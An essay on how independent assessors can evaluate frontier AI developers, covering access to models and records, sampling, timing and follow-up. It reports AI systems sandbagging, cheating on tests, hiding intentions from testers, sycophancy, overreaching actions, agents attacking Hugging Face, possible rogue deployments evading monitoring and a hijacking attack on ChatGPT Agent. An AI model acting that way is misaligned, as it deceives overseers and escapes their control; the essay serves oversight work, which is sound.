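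Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are the text a model writes before it answers. They help an assessor catch a model that fails a test on purpose or passes it by cheating. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning when it evaluated the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. This kind of access was no longer unusual by early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided raw reasoning from their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

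A model's reasoning trace may leave out what actually led to its answer, so a trace that shows nothing concerning is weaker evidence than it looks. If training penalised the model for stating bad intentions, it may still have them but no longer state them. Sharing traces with assessors also carries a commercial risk, because a rival could use leaked traces to train its own model.

With black-box access, the assessor sends queries and reads the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and permission to train the model further on the assessor's own data. White-box access covers the model's whole internal computation.

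Looking inside a model helps assessors most when the behaviour they are testing for is rare. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful step in some situation, an assessor who runs the situation 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that step. If a single token decides the step, the assessor can read the 0.1% directly from the model's token probabilities. Training the model further can also reveal abilities that prompts alone miss. But outsiders can use token probabilities to work out parts of the model's design, and white-box access might help someone reconstruct its weights. Developers can reduce these risks by letting assessors run their methods through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

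Intermediate checkpoints and training data show how the final model came to behave as it does. If a checkpoint from halfway through training deceives its testers in 5% of runs and the final model never does, training may have removed the deception, or the model may have learned to recognise the tests. An assessor with only the final model wouldn't know about the earlier deception, and so would have no reason to investigate why it stopped. The training data may show that the model had already seen the answers to a test, or that training rewarded the behaviour in question.

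This material is among the most useful a competitor could steal, because methods for selecting and generating data are easy to copy. The assessor may not need a copy of the data. Charnock and colleagues list controlled queries as an option. For example, an assessor might ask how many documents discuss a particular pathogen and get back only the number.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, they combine these options into three Access Levels, which are separate from the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues use for audits. The lowest, AL1, consists of black-box access (including to versions without safeguards), basic information about the model and at least 20 business days. They interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to provide at least this much. AL2 adds grey-box access and more information, and they consider it clearly feasible for developers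 today. AL3 adds white-box access. In January, they said no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model.

### Access to records and people

Testing a model cannot supply the evidence needed for a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use." Monitoring logs show what the models did and when the monitor was running. Internal test reports show whether the developer left a bad result out of its public account. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, as well as a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

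The records assessors see may include customers' conversations, and a list of what a monitor misses would also show people how to evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving assessors accounts that expire automatically, limiting access to what each person's task requires, and logging the files each assessor opens.

A developer that won't show its records can still answer questions about them. In 2025 OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" for METR, and METR became more confident that its own GPT-5 results weren't misleading. Such answers reveal few secrets, but the assessor has to take the developer's word for them. A specific false answer would, however, be harder to excuse than an omission.

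Interviews can reveal faults that nobody wrote down. An engineer may know that a monitor fails whenever a certain server is busy, or that the on-call team ignores its alerts. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR interviewed key employees and read internal documents. Interviews take staff time, and the company can't redact a remark before the assessor hears it. Employees can also be mistaken, which is a reason to require confirmation or an attestation before publication, as in Apollo's pilot.

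An assessor with access like an employee's can look around without requesting each item separately, so it is less likely to miss a fault because it didn't know what to ask for. While reading project notes, for example, it might find a second monitoring system that the safety report never mentioned and that has been broken for a month. Mother Jones reports that METR's October proposal for such access includes training code and the company's simulation tools. An assessor with that much access could leak almost anything, and after months among the staff it might find it harder to criticise them.

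Employee-like access isn't necessary for every claim, and one kind of access often can't replace another. A trigger hidden in a model may be very hard to find with queries, even if the assessor has the entire training dataset. An assessor with only five days can't make much use of 10,000 documents. An assessor with limited bargaining power should ask first for the access that could disprove the claim it is assessing. For the claim about internal use, complete logs would be more useful than white-box access.

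### When the developer chooses the evidence

Genuine records can still mislead an assessor if the developer chose which ones to share. Suppose a company has 40 weeks of monitoring logs, and its monitor failed in four of them. It gives the assessor ten weeks of logs, all from weeks when the monitor worked, so the assessor finds no failures. A reader who knows how the company chose the logs should learn almost nothing from that result, because a company with a faulty monitor could provide the same ten weeks of logs as a company with a perfect one.

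Now suppose the assessor draws ten weeks at random. The first of the four bad weeks falls outside the draw with probability 30/40. If it does, the second falls outside with probability 29/39, and so on. The chance of missing all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The random draw has about a 70% chance of finding at least one failure. Drawing 20 weeks would raise that to about 95%.

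An honest developer can still mislead assessors through the records and staff it selects. A helpful manager might choose the weeks with the most complete logs, but logs are often incomplete when something has gone wrong. A manager recommending people to interview will probably suggest colleagues who explain things well and get on with management.

The first remedy is an index that lists every log, test run and incident report in scope by date and type, without the contents. Two results in economic theory suggest this would help. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods has reason to reveal nearly everything, because sceptical buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality. Ronald Dye added in 1985 that this pressure weakens if buyers can't tell whether the seller has anything to reveal. With an index, the assessor knows which records exist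 and can notice when the developer withholds one. The developer may still have a good reason to withhold it, such as protecting a trade secret.

A developer could also leave records off the index. To check for this, the assessor can take something it learned elsewhere, such as an incident an employee mentioned or a training run that appears in the computing bills, and look for it in the index. Financial auditors do much the same when they pick goods in a warehouse and look for them in the accounts.

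Once the assessor has the index, it can draw records at random. If none of them is faulty, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of faulty records in the archive, provided the assessor would recognise a fault. This bound doesn't hold if the developer chooses the records. But random draws are a poor way to find one decisive document, so the assessor should also pick some records that it finds suspicious and report those results separately.

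Some sampled records will contain customer data or valuable secrets. The contract can let the developer withhold these for listed reasons if the assessor publishes how many the developer withheld. A cautious reader can then count each withheld record as faulty. If the developer withholds 15 of 300 records and the other 285 show no faults, the fault rate in the sample could still be as high as 5%.

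Random draws work for interviews too. If the assessor draws 20 names from the staff list of the relevant teams, it will hear from some people no manager would have suggested. The draw also gives the interviewees some protection, because none of them asked to be interviewed and management can't easily tell which of the 20 made a complaint.

The third remedy is a published list of refused requests, which Transluce has already secured. During its pilot, Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The list will be more informative if OpenAI also gives its reasons, since a long list of refusals might only mean that Transluce asked for too much. The index would still be useful, because the list can't include records that Transluce didn't know about.

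### Three arrangements from 2026

The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with two arrangements at OpenAI. Apollo's pilot, the fourth part of OpenAI's November programme, has its own negotiated limits.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | METR–Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced 15 October | Announced in mid-November. Transluce has six weeks from early December | 21 July to 11 August |
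| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR: misaligned behaviour in one training run, and probably a monitor. Transluce: internal alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals | Monitoring of internal agents |
| Records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | METR: checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records. Transluce: selected tests and many transcripts | Internal code and documentation |
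| Staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves which researchers Transluce can talk to | Some technical staff |
| Public result | METR's own findings, with narrow redactions | Reports by METR and Transluce, and some of Goodfire's findings | A broad summary |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to giving outside assessors the access employees have. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

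This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is building, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that only METR had reached it. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

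Tiers let a company start cautiously with an assessor it doesn't know. But Anthropic decides who moves up, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. An assessor hoping for a higher tier has a reason to be lenient, even if no money is involved. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for each tier.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot make its examiners leave. Bank supervision also suggests that assessors may become too familiar with the company they assess. A 2009 report by David Beim, a finance professor, for the New York Fed described supervisors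 who deferred too much to the banks.

The METR–Redwood pilot gave two people deep access to one subject. Reuters reports that each organisation sent one researcher, that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and that their company devices never left the premises. These precautions made theft harder without restricting which code the researchers could read, but an escort may discourage employees from speaking frankly. The dates allow for 16 working days, or 32 person-days.

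METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during the pilot, which is decent evidence that even a small team learns a lot from inside access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The secrecy is understandable, but a reader of the summary can't judge how serious any remaining weaknesses are. The review covered the monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the pilot.

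In the November programme, OpenAI sets the scope of each assessment and leaves the assessor some freedom within it. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR would set its own priorities and decide what to search for in that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI chose the run, but choosing the largest is fairly reassuring because it leaves less room to pick one that happens to look good. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed.

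Transluce can use its own tools and will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because outsiders have no other way to test them. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part. This lets OpenAI screen for security problems and conflicts of interest, but could also let it turn away a troublesome critic.

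Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which seems to be the kind of white-box work that Charnock and colleagues had not found at any closed developer in January. OpenAI has therefore given the deepest access to its models to the assessor whose findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### Trade secrets and blind spots

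Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, the amount of computing power a company uses for one stage of training would interest a rival, and it might also help an assessor judge how quickly a dangerous ability will grow.

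Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor who works with rival developers, as METR does, could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly for this reason, though Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what METR's team is doing. This protects secrets better than a promise of confidentiality would, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can check the team's reasoning, which is a drawback for a small organisation.

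Critics of OpenAI's programme worry about what the assessors will miss with narrow scopes and no access to internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, argued after the announcement that auditors need employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job," NPR reports. Messages are useful evidence because people write most of them without an assessor in mind. If an engineer writes "the monitor is down again, just restart it," that probably won't appear in a safety report.

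OpenAI has reasons to hesitate before sharing internal messages with assessors. The messages mix technical work with personal matters, legal advice and customer information, and employees who expect an assessor to read them may have their franker conversations elsewhere. But ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems as their work requires. These are at least as sensitive as most technical chat.

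As a compromise, the company could let assessors search a few technical channels on a company device, using their own search terms. A company lawyer could remove privileged messages and record how many were removed. To limit the work, the assessor could search only ten weeks, drawn at random from the past year, when staff did not yet know that anyone outside would read their messages.

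## Deciding when to assess, before or after outcome evidence

Outcome evidence shows what a system did in real use, so it isn't available until the system has been used. For example, an assessor can draw ten weeks of staff messages at random only after the staff have written them. An assessor who starts earlier has to rely on tests and documents that predict what the system will do, but may still be able to prevent harm. Waiting for outcome evidence lets the assessor learn more, though by then they may be able to change very little.

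METR faced this problem in the spring of 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%.

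METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls this evidence inadequate and says the reviewers would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if they had had nothing else. They agreed because of METR's own tests, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, and the public would have had the model all that time even if Anthropic had been wrong.

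### Dates before release

Before training, there is no model to test, but the assessor can review the plan, including which behaviour the company intends to reward and how it will secure the result. The plan is still easy to change at this stage, but it is hard to predict what the model will be like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models and their training get larger.

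During training, the assessor can test checkpoints and look for signs that the model is learning to cheat. The developer can still change its plans, although this may waste computing it has already paid for. It can also reply, sometimes correctly, that later training will fix the problem.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. An assessor who starts work at release is too late to get the developer to add a safeguard that was missing during development.

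Before internal use, the model is finished but has had little chance to do harm. This is the last point at which an assessment could prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which internal agents caused. Anthropic's August report has a section on the company's own review before internal deployment, so an outside assessor could check that review instead of starting from scratch. Timing the assessment is difficult because staff want to use a new model at once, and internal use may begin with a handful of researchers, without a clear start date.

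Assessment just before release is the most familiar kind. The assessor can test the version that customers will get, with its safeguards in place. But by then the developer has usually chosen a launch date, and every extra day of testing has a downside for the developer.

METR's report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, is an early example of the time pressure. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent scaffolds (harnesses), and that it expected more effort at elicitation to produce higher scores. METR added that capability testing before deployment was not enough by itself to manage risk.

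More time would have helped with the scores but not with that last objection, because some faults appear only when many people use a product. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* says OpenAI's tests missed that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with its users. The article suggests outside experts might have spotted the mistake. That is possible, but users found it without any special access.

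### Assessing at fixed intervals

A developer can avoid an assessment tied to release by keeping a model for internal use, but it can avoid one that happens every six months only by withdrawing from the arrangement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release.

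METR tried this with its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. The report covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's security and monitoring.

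The four companies had no right to approve the report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Announcing the participants at the start would fix this, although some companies might then refuse to join.

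METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its website lists a second exercise for August to October, which matches the weeks it spent at Anthropic. Finding out how the risk has changed across the industry would require asking the same four companies the same questions again.

It is tempting to make the interval as short as possible. Suppose an assessment takes place every T months and finds an existing fault with probability d each time, independently of earlier attempts. A fault that appears at a random moment waits T/2 months on average for the next assessment. The assessor will miss it (1 − d)/d times on average before finding it, and each miss costs another T months. The average delay is therefore

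T/2 + T(1 − d)/d = T(1/d − 1/2).

With an assessment every six months and a detection rate of 60%, the average delay before detection is 7 months. Assessing every three months at the same detection rate cuts the delay to 3.5 months. But if the assessor has to rush and the detection rate falls to 30%, the delay rises to 8.5 months, longer than with six-month assessments.

Anthropic plans to publish its own risk reports every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Outside reviewers could follow the same schedule, but their reviews take time too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report, yet it came out on 20 October, about two months after the August report it covers.

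### Investigating after an incident

After an incident, an assessor no longer has to guess whether the system would do something harmful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face and draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning, which no test before release could have supplied.

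The investigators focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July and planned to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about how it had built the datasets, and again on 15 and 16 August, after the investigators had pointed out that the data were incomplete. They had misread a recurring label in the agents' messages and learned what it meant only on the third visit. The report would have been worse if they had published it after the first two days.

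METR published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident. It used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, so an assessor without a sponsor or the developer's help may be unable to investigate a large incident quickly.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training. METR also did not examine the planned fixes. It could therefore establish much of what the agents had done, but not whether training had caused it or whether the fixes would prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both questions. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower early investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. An assessor could do a narrow investigation first and a fuller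 one later, as long as the early report states that the causes are still unknown.

The contract for such an investigation is likely to be weak if the two sides negotiate it during an emergency. METR also disclosed that it worried a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Other assessors would not have this worry to the same degree. A standing arrangement reduces both problems. METR's arrangement at Anthropic already covers incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

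### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system has a serious fault, and the fault would cost 100 units if nobody found it. The expected loss is then 5 units. If the developer fixes every fault the assessor finds, the expected loss averted is

5 × detection rate × share of the loss still avoidable.

| Date of assessment | Detection rate | Share still avoidable | Expected loss averted |
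|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Before internal use | 40% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Before release | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Six months after release | 90% | 20% | 0.9 |

The assessment before internal use has the highest value, even though the assessor finds fewer than half the faults. The assessment six months after release finds nearly all of them, but by then most of the damage is done. Even if it found every fault, its value would rise only to 1.0.

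The ranking of assessment dates depends on the kind of fault. The table assumes that half the loss occurs, or becomes unavoidable, before release, as it might with agents that subvert the company's own systems. If the danger is that customers will use the model to build a weapon, internal use does little harm. In that case, 80% of the loss might still be avoidable before release, and an assessment at that date would avert 2.4 units and be the best choice.

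A short testing window can also make the assessment before release less valuable than the review six months later. If the assessor has time to find only 30% of faults, the value of the earlier assessment drops from 1.5 to 0.75.

Assessing before training is worthwhile when the fault is visible in the plan. If the company is about to reward a model for passing tests that it could pass by cheating, an assessor who reads the training code might have a 50% chance of noticing, which would avert 2.5 units of loss. A late assessment does best when harm builds up slowly. If sycophancy does most of its damage over several years, 80% of the loss might still be avoidable after six months. The late assessment would then avert 3.6 units, twice as much as any other date in the table.

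The 5% chance of a fault and the 100 units multiply every row equally, so they affect whether an assessment is worth its price but not the order of the rows. If each assessment costs 1 unit, only the two in the middle of the table are worth doing. If the chance of a fault doubled to 10%, the assessment before training would break even and the late one would be worth doing.

Assuming that the developer fixes everything is optimistic when the assessor has no authority. A developer may well be less willing to act the week before a launch. If it acts on 80% of findings before internal use but only 40% just before release, the earlier assessment averts 1.4 units and the later one 0.6.

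### What a clean record shows

Waiting for outcome evidence is most useful when the fault would often cause visible problems. If a broken monitor would cause a visible problem in 20% of weeks, the chance of seeing none in 26 weeks is only 0.3%, so six months without a problem would nearly rule out the fault. METR's use of the public record on Opus 4.6 was reasonable for a similar reason. A model that could automate a whole field of research would probably have produced some visible evidence of it after months of use by so many people.

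The same absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. An observer who can't tell them apart starts with a 50% chance that a given company is the careless one. If that company goes two years without a catastrophe, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance to 47%. After ten years it is still 38%. The rule of three also shows that a few years without a catastrophe can't rule out a yearly rate of several per cent.

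A clean record also requires that somebody would have noticed the event. Nobody would report a rogue deployment that had successfully hidden itself.

Near misses give the assessor more evidence. In its progress report, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The deceptive and overreaching actions are common enough to count and compare from one quarter to the next. The lack of known power-seeking cases is reassuring only to the extent that METR and the companies would have spotted one.

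### Judging earlier decisions by how they turned out

Outcome evidence can distort an assessor's view of the decisions that led to the outcome, an effect called outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a doctor's decision to operate. People who read that the patient had survived rated the decision more highly than people who read that the patient had died, although both groups had the same information about the risks.

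Assessors will be inclined to find that a developer was reckless if they assess it after an incident, and to excuse a reckless decision that happened to turn out well if they assess it after a year without incidents. The second error is probably more common, because most reckless decisions do no visible harm.

People also tend to believe after an event that they could have seen it coming. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident wrote an essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, about how little she had expected it, though many people now see it as an obvious result of giving persistent agents impossible tasks. To judge whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, an assessor ought to find out what specialists were predicting in June.

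A good partial remedy is to grade the rigour of a developer's argument separately from agreement with its conclusion, as METR does in its reviews. For Opus 4.6, METR gave Anthropic's main claim "significant issues" for rigour and "agree" for the conclusion. METR (2026) also recommends the original version of that review, because it covers the risk report as METR first received it, including a survey summary that counted one missing answer as a negative one. If METR had published only its agreement, a developer could have concluded that a weak survey is good enough.

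A stricter remedy is to give a second reviewer only the documents that existed when the developer made its decision, without saying what happened next. This works for little-known decisions, but it would be hard to find a qualified reviewer who hadn't heard the outcome of a famous incident.

Readers should apply the same caution when judging assessors. Even a good assessment leaves some risk, so some failures will occur even after an assessor has honestly given a pass. If the public treats every such failure as proof of incompetence, assessors will learn to pass almost nothing.

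### How quickly a report ages

METR published the Frontier Risk Report nine weeks after its assessment window closed. If there were a 10% chance each week that a developer made a change big enough to overturn a finding, the finding would have only a 39% chance of still being valid after nine weeks. For a finding about something more stable, such as who can halt a deployment, the weekly chance might be 1%, and the finding would still have a 91% chance of holding. METR expected its conclusion to weaken because it thought rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months.

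METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research took longer to appear. It covers models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August and September, and a third in September and October. By the time readers learned that the risk from the July models had been low, the company already had two newer models. METR partly addressed this by publishing its October assessment on the same day.

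When newer evidence contradicts an old claim, the claim may have been wrong from the start or may have become outdated. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, points out that in August Anthropic did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR then found roughly that pace in October. The October figure can't show what was true in July, so METR's separate review of the July models was useful.

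A report can also become outdated because the developer has improved since the assessment. METR and Redwood published the vulnerabilities from their pilot at OpenAI on 22 October, when the findings were already three months old. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but CNA notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes, so readers in October could not be sure the fixes worked.

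Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Part of that gap is delay, which staff already inside the company can shorten but not eliminate, because checking and redaction take weeks however good the access is.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

Assessors can assess a developer more than once. In the worked example, an assessment before internal use averts 1.8 units. If a second assessment before release makes errors independently of the first, it would find 60% of the remaining faults and avert another 0.9 units. If it instead finds everything the first found plus some more, it would avert only another 0.5.

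Early and late assessments are more useful together if the early one includes predictions that the assessor can check in the late one. Before release, the assessor could write down how likely it thinks certain events are and deposit the list with a third party who will publish it on a set date. This protects the late assessment from hindsight bias and gradually builds a record of how good the assessor's judgement is.

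The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. If the assessor gives an event probability p, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An assessor who says 10% scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. If the assessor really believes the chance is q, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

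Only the first term depends on what the assessor reports, and it is smallest when p equals q. The assessor therefore does best on average by reporting what it believes.

A forecast has to be specific enough to score. METR's expectation that rogue deployments would become "substantially" more robust is sensible but has no threshold or probability. A scorable version might give a 70% chance that, by the end of the year, agents at one of the four companies could keep a rogue deployment running for a week despite an active search. The assessor would also have to name the test that will determine whether the forecast was right.

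Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR later estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Readers who rely on these experts would benefit from knowing that they had underestimated the speed-up, but the outcome is still too uncertain to score their expectations cleanly. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, while METR got 1.9 on the company's index by including newer, unreleased models.

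A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If an assessor gives a 60% chance that agents will bypass a monitor and the developer then replaces the monitor, the forecast will look bad when no bypass occurs. Assessors should therefore make their forecasts conditional, for example on the developer releasing the system unchanged, and a forecast should not be scored if its condition isn't met.

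Scoring forecasts works badly for rare events. Suppose an assessor correctly gives each of 50 independent events a 1% chance. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, and then a rival who said 0% every time gets the better score. It would take on the order of a thousand forecasts to tell reliably that an assessor who says 1% is better than one who says 2%. Assessors should therefore mostly forecast events that happen often enough to score, such as confirmed bypasses of a monitor in the first month, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to catastrophes.

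### Expiry dates and triggers for reassessment

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold. An assessor without authority can withdraw its own conclusion, though not a company's right to use the system. It might set its report to expire after 90 days, or earlier if one of a few listed events occurs. The developer would then have to stop citing it.

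Triggers for reassessment could include the internal use of a more capable model, new permissions for agents, the removal or failure of a monitor that the conclusion depended on, and any serious incident. The contract should require the developer to report each of these within a few days. A developer that doesn't want a reassessment can call its new model an update, so the contract also needs triggers that are harder to redefine, such as an increase in training compute or in a test score.

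Test scores may not remain reliable triggers for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test that the old model already passes almost perfectly can't show that the new one is better. The fixed date should therefore stay in the contract even if the triggers seem thorough.

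With too many triggers for reassessment, a company that changes its agents' software every week would be reassessed constantly, and its staff would start to treat the assessor's questions as a formality. A small change could instead trigger a one- or two-day check of whether the old conclusion still holds, with a full assessment only if it doesn't.

### Fees and warranties that depend on outcomes

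An assessor's pay can also depend on evidence that arrives after the assessment. The developer might put part of the fee in escrow, to be released a year later according to how accurate the assessor was. Or the assessor might give a warranty, promising to pay a set sum if a fault it should have found causes trouble within the year.

Paying assessors for accuracy, judged against the later outcome, differs from paying them according to their findings, because they don't earn more for either conclusion when they deliver the report. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked the same way, except that it used a back-check instead of the outcome to judge accuracy.

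A simple warranty doesn't quite meet this standard, because the assessor pays for a false pass but not for a false alarm, and so can protect itself by failing everyone. A fee based on the Brier score treats both errors alike. Suppose the fee is $200,000 minus $100,000 × (p − o)², where p is the stated chance that a defined fault will appear within a year, and o is 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't. An assessor who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% expects to lose $16,000 of its fee. If it reports 5% to make the developer look safer, it expects to lose $18,250.

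Shading the number therefore costs the assessor only $2,250 on average. That may keep a careless assessor honest, but it is too little to offset the loss of a developer's future business, which was $2 million in the earlier example about honest reporting. To outweigh that loss, the $100,000 in the formula would have to be about $89 million, so outcome-based fees can supplement independent funding but can't replace it.

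Warranties are least effective at encouraging careful assessment where the stakes are highest. Suppose careful work costs an assessor an extra $100,000 and lowers the chance of a catastrophic failure from 0.2% to 0.1%. A warranty makes the extra care financially worthwhile only if the assessor would have to pay at least $100 million after a failure, which no small nonprofit has. With a smaller warranty, careful and careless assessors will almost always collect the same full fee, and the careless ones will have spent less.

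A back-checker with its own access could decide whether the fault appeared. Neither the developer nor the assessor should decide, because the developer holds most of the logs and may prefer that nobody finds out, and the assessor's payment depends on the answer. This kind of payment works best for faults that the back-checker can confirm within a few months, such as a monitor that misses staged attacks.

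## Getting findings acted on without the power to compel

An assessor may prove that a monitor misses half of all staged attacks, but only the developer can repair it, and the assessor can't order the repair. The assessor has to get the finding to people who can fix the monitor, or to people whose reaction the developer worries about.

### The engineers who own the fault

Reporting a fault to the developer's engineers is usually the quickest way to get it fixed, because they can fix many faults without asking anyone. They need enough detail to reproduce the problem, and a working demonstration helps because a proven attack is harder to put off than a theoretical weakness. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique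 for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

This route fails if the engineers don't see what a finding means, or if the fix would delay something they have no authority to delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, describes missed chances of this kind before the Hugging Face attack. In May an OpenAI team noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but didn't see why it mattered. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

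### A committee that can delay a release

A finding that might delay a launch has to reach someone senior enough to accept the delay. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can already approach directly. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, they secured an oversight role for the committee, which can require safety measures up to halting a release, something no assessor can do.

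Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested a delay of models on two occasions. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back. This second kind of delay is promising for assessors, who can suggest good questions for the committee to ask before a release goes ahead.

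The quoted testimony doesn't show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether any outsider's work prompted the requests. Not For Private Gain also points out that the committee's members serve part-time and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The group wants stronger oversight and so has reason to emphasize the gaps, but OpenAI could settle the staffing question by naming the people who do the work.

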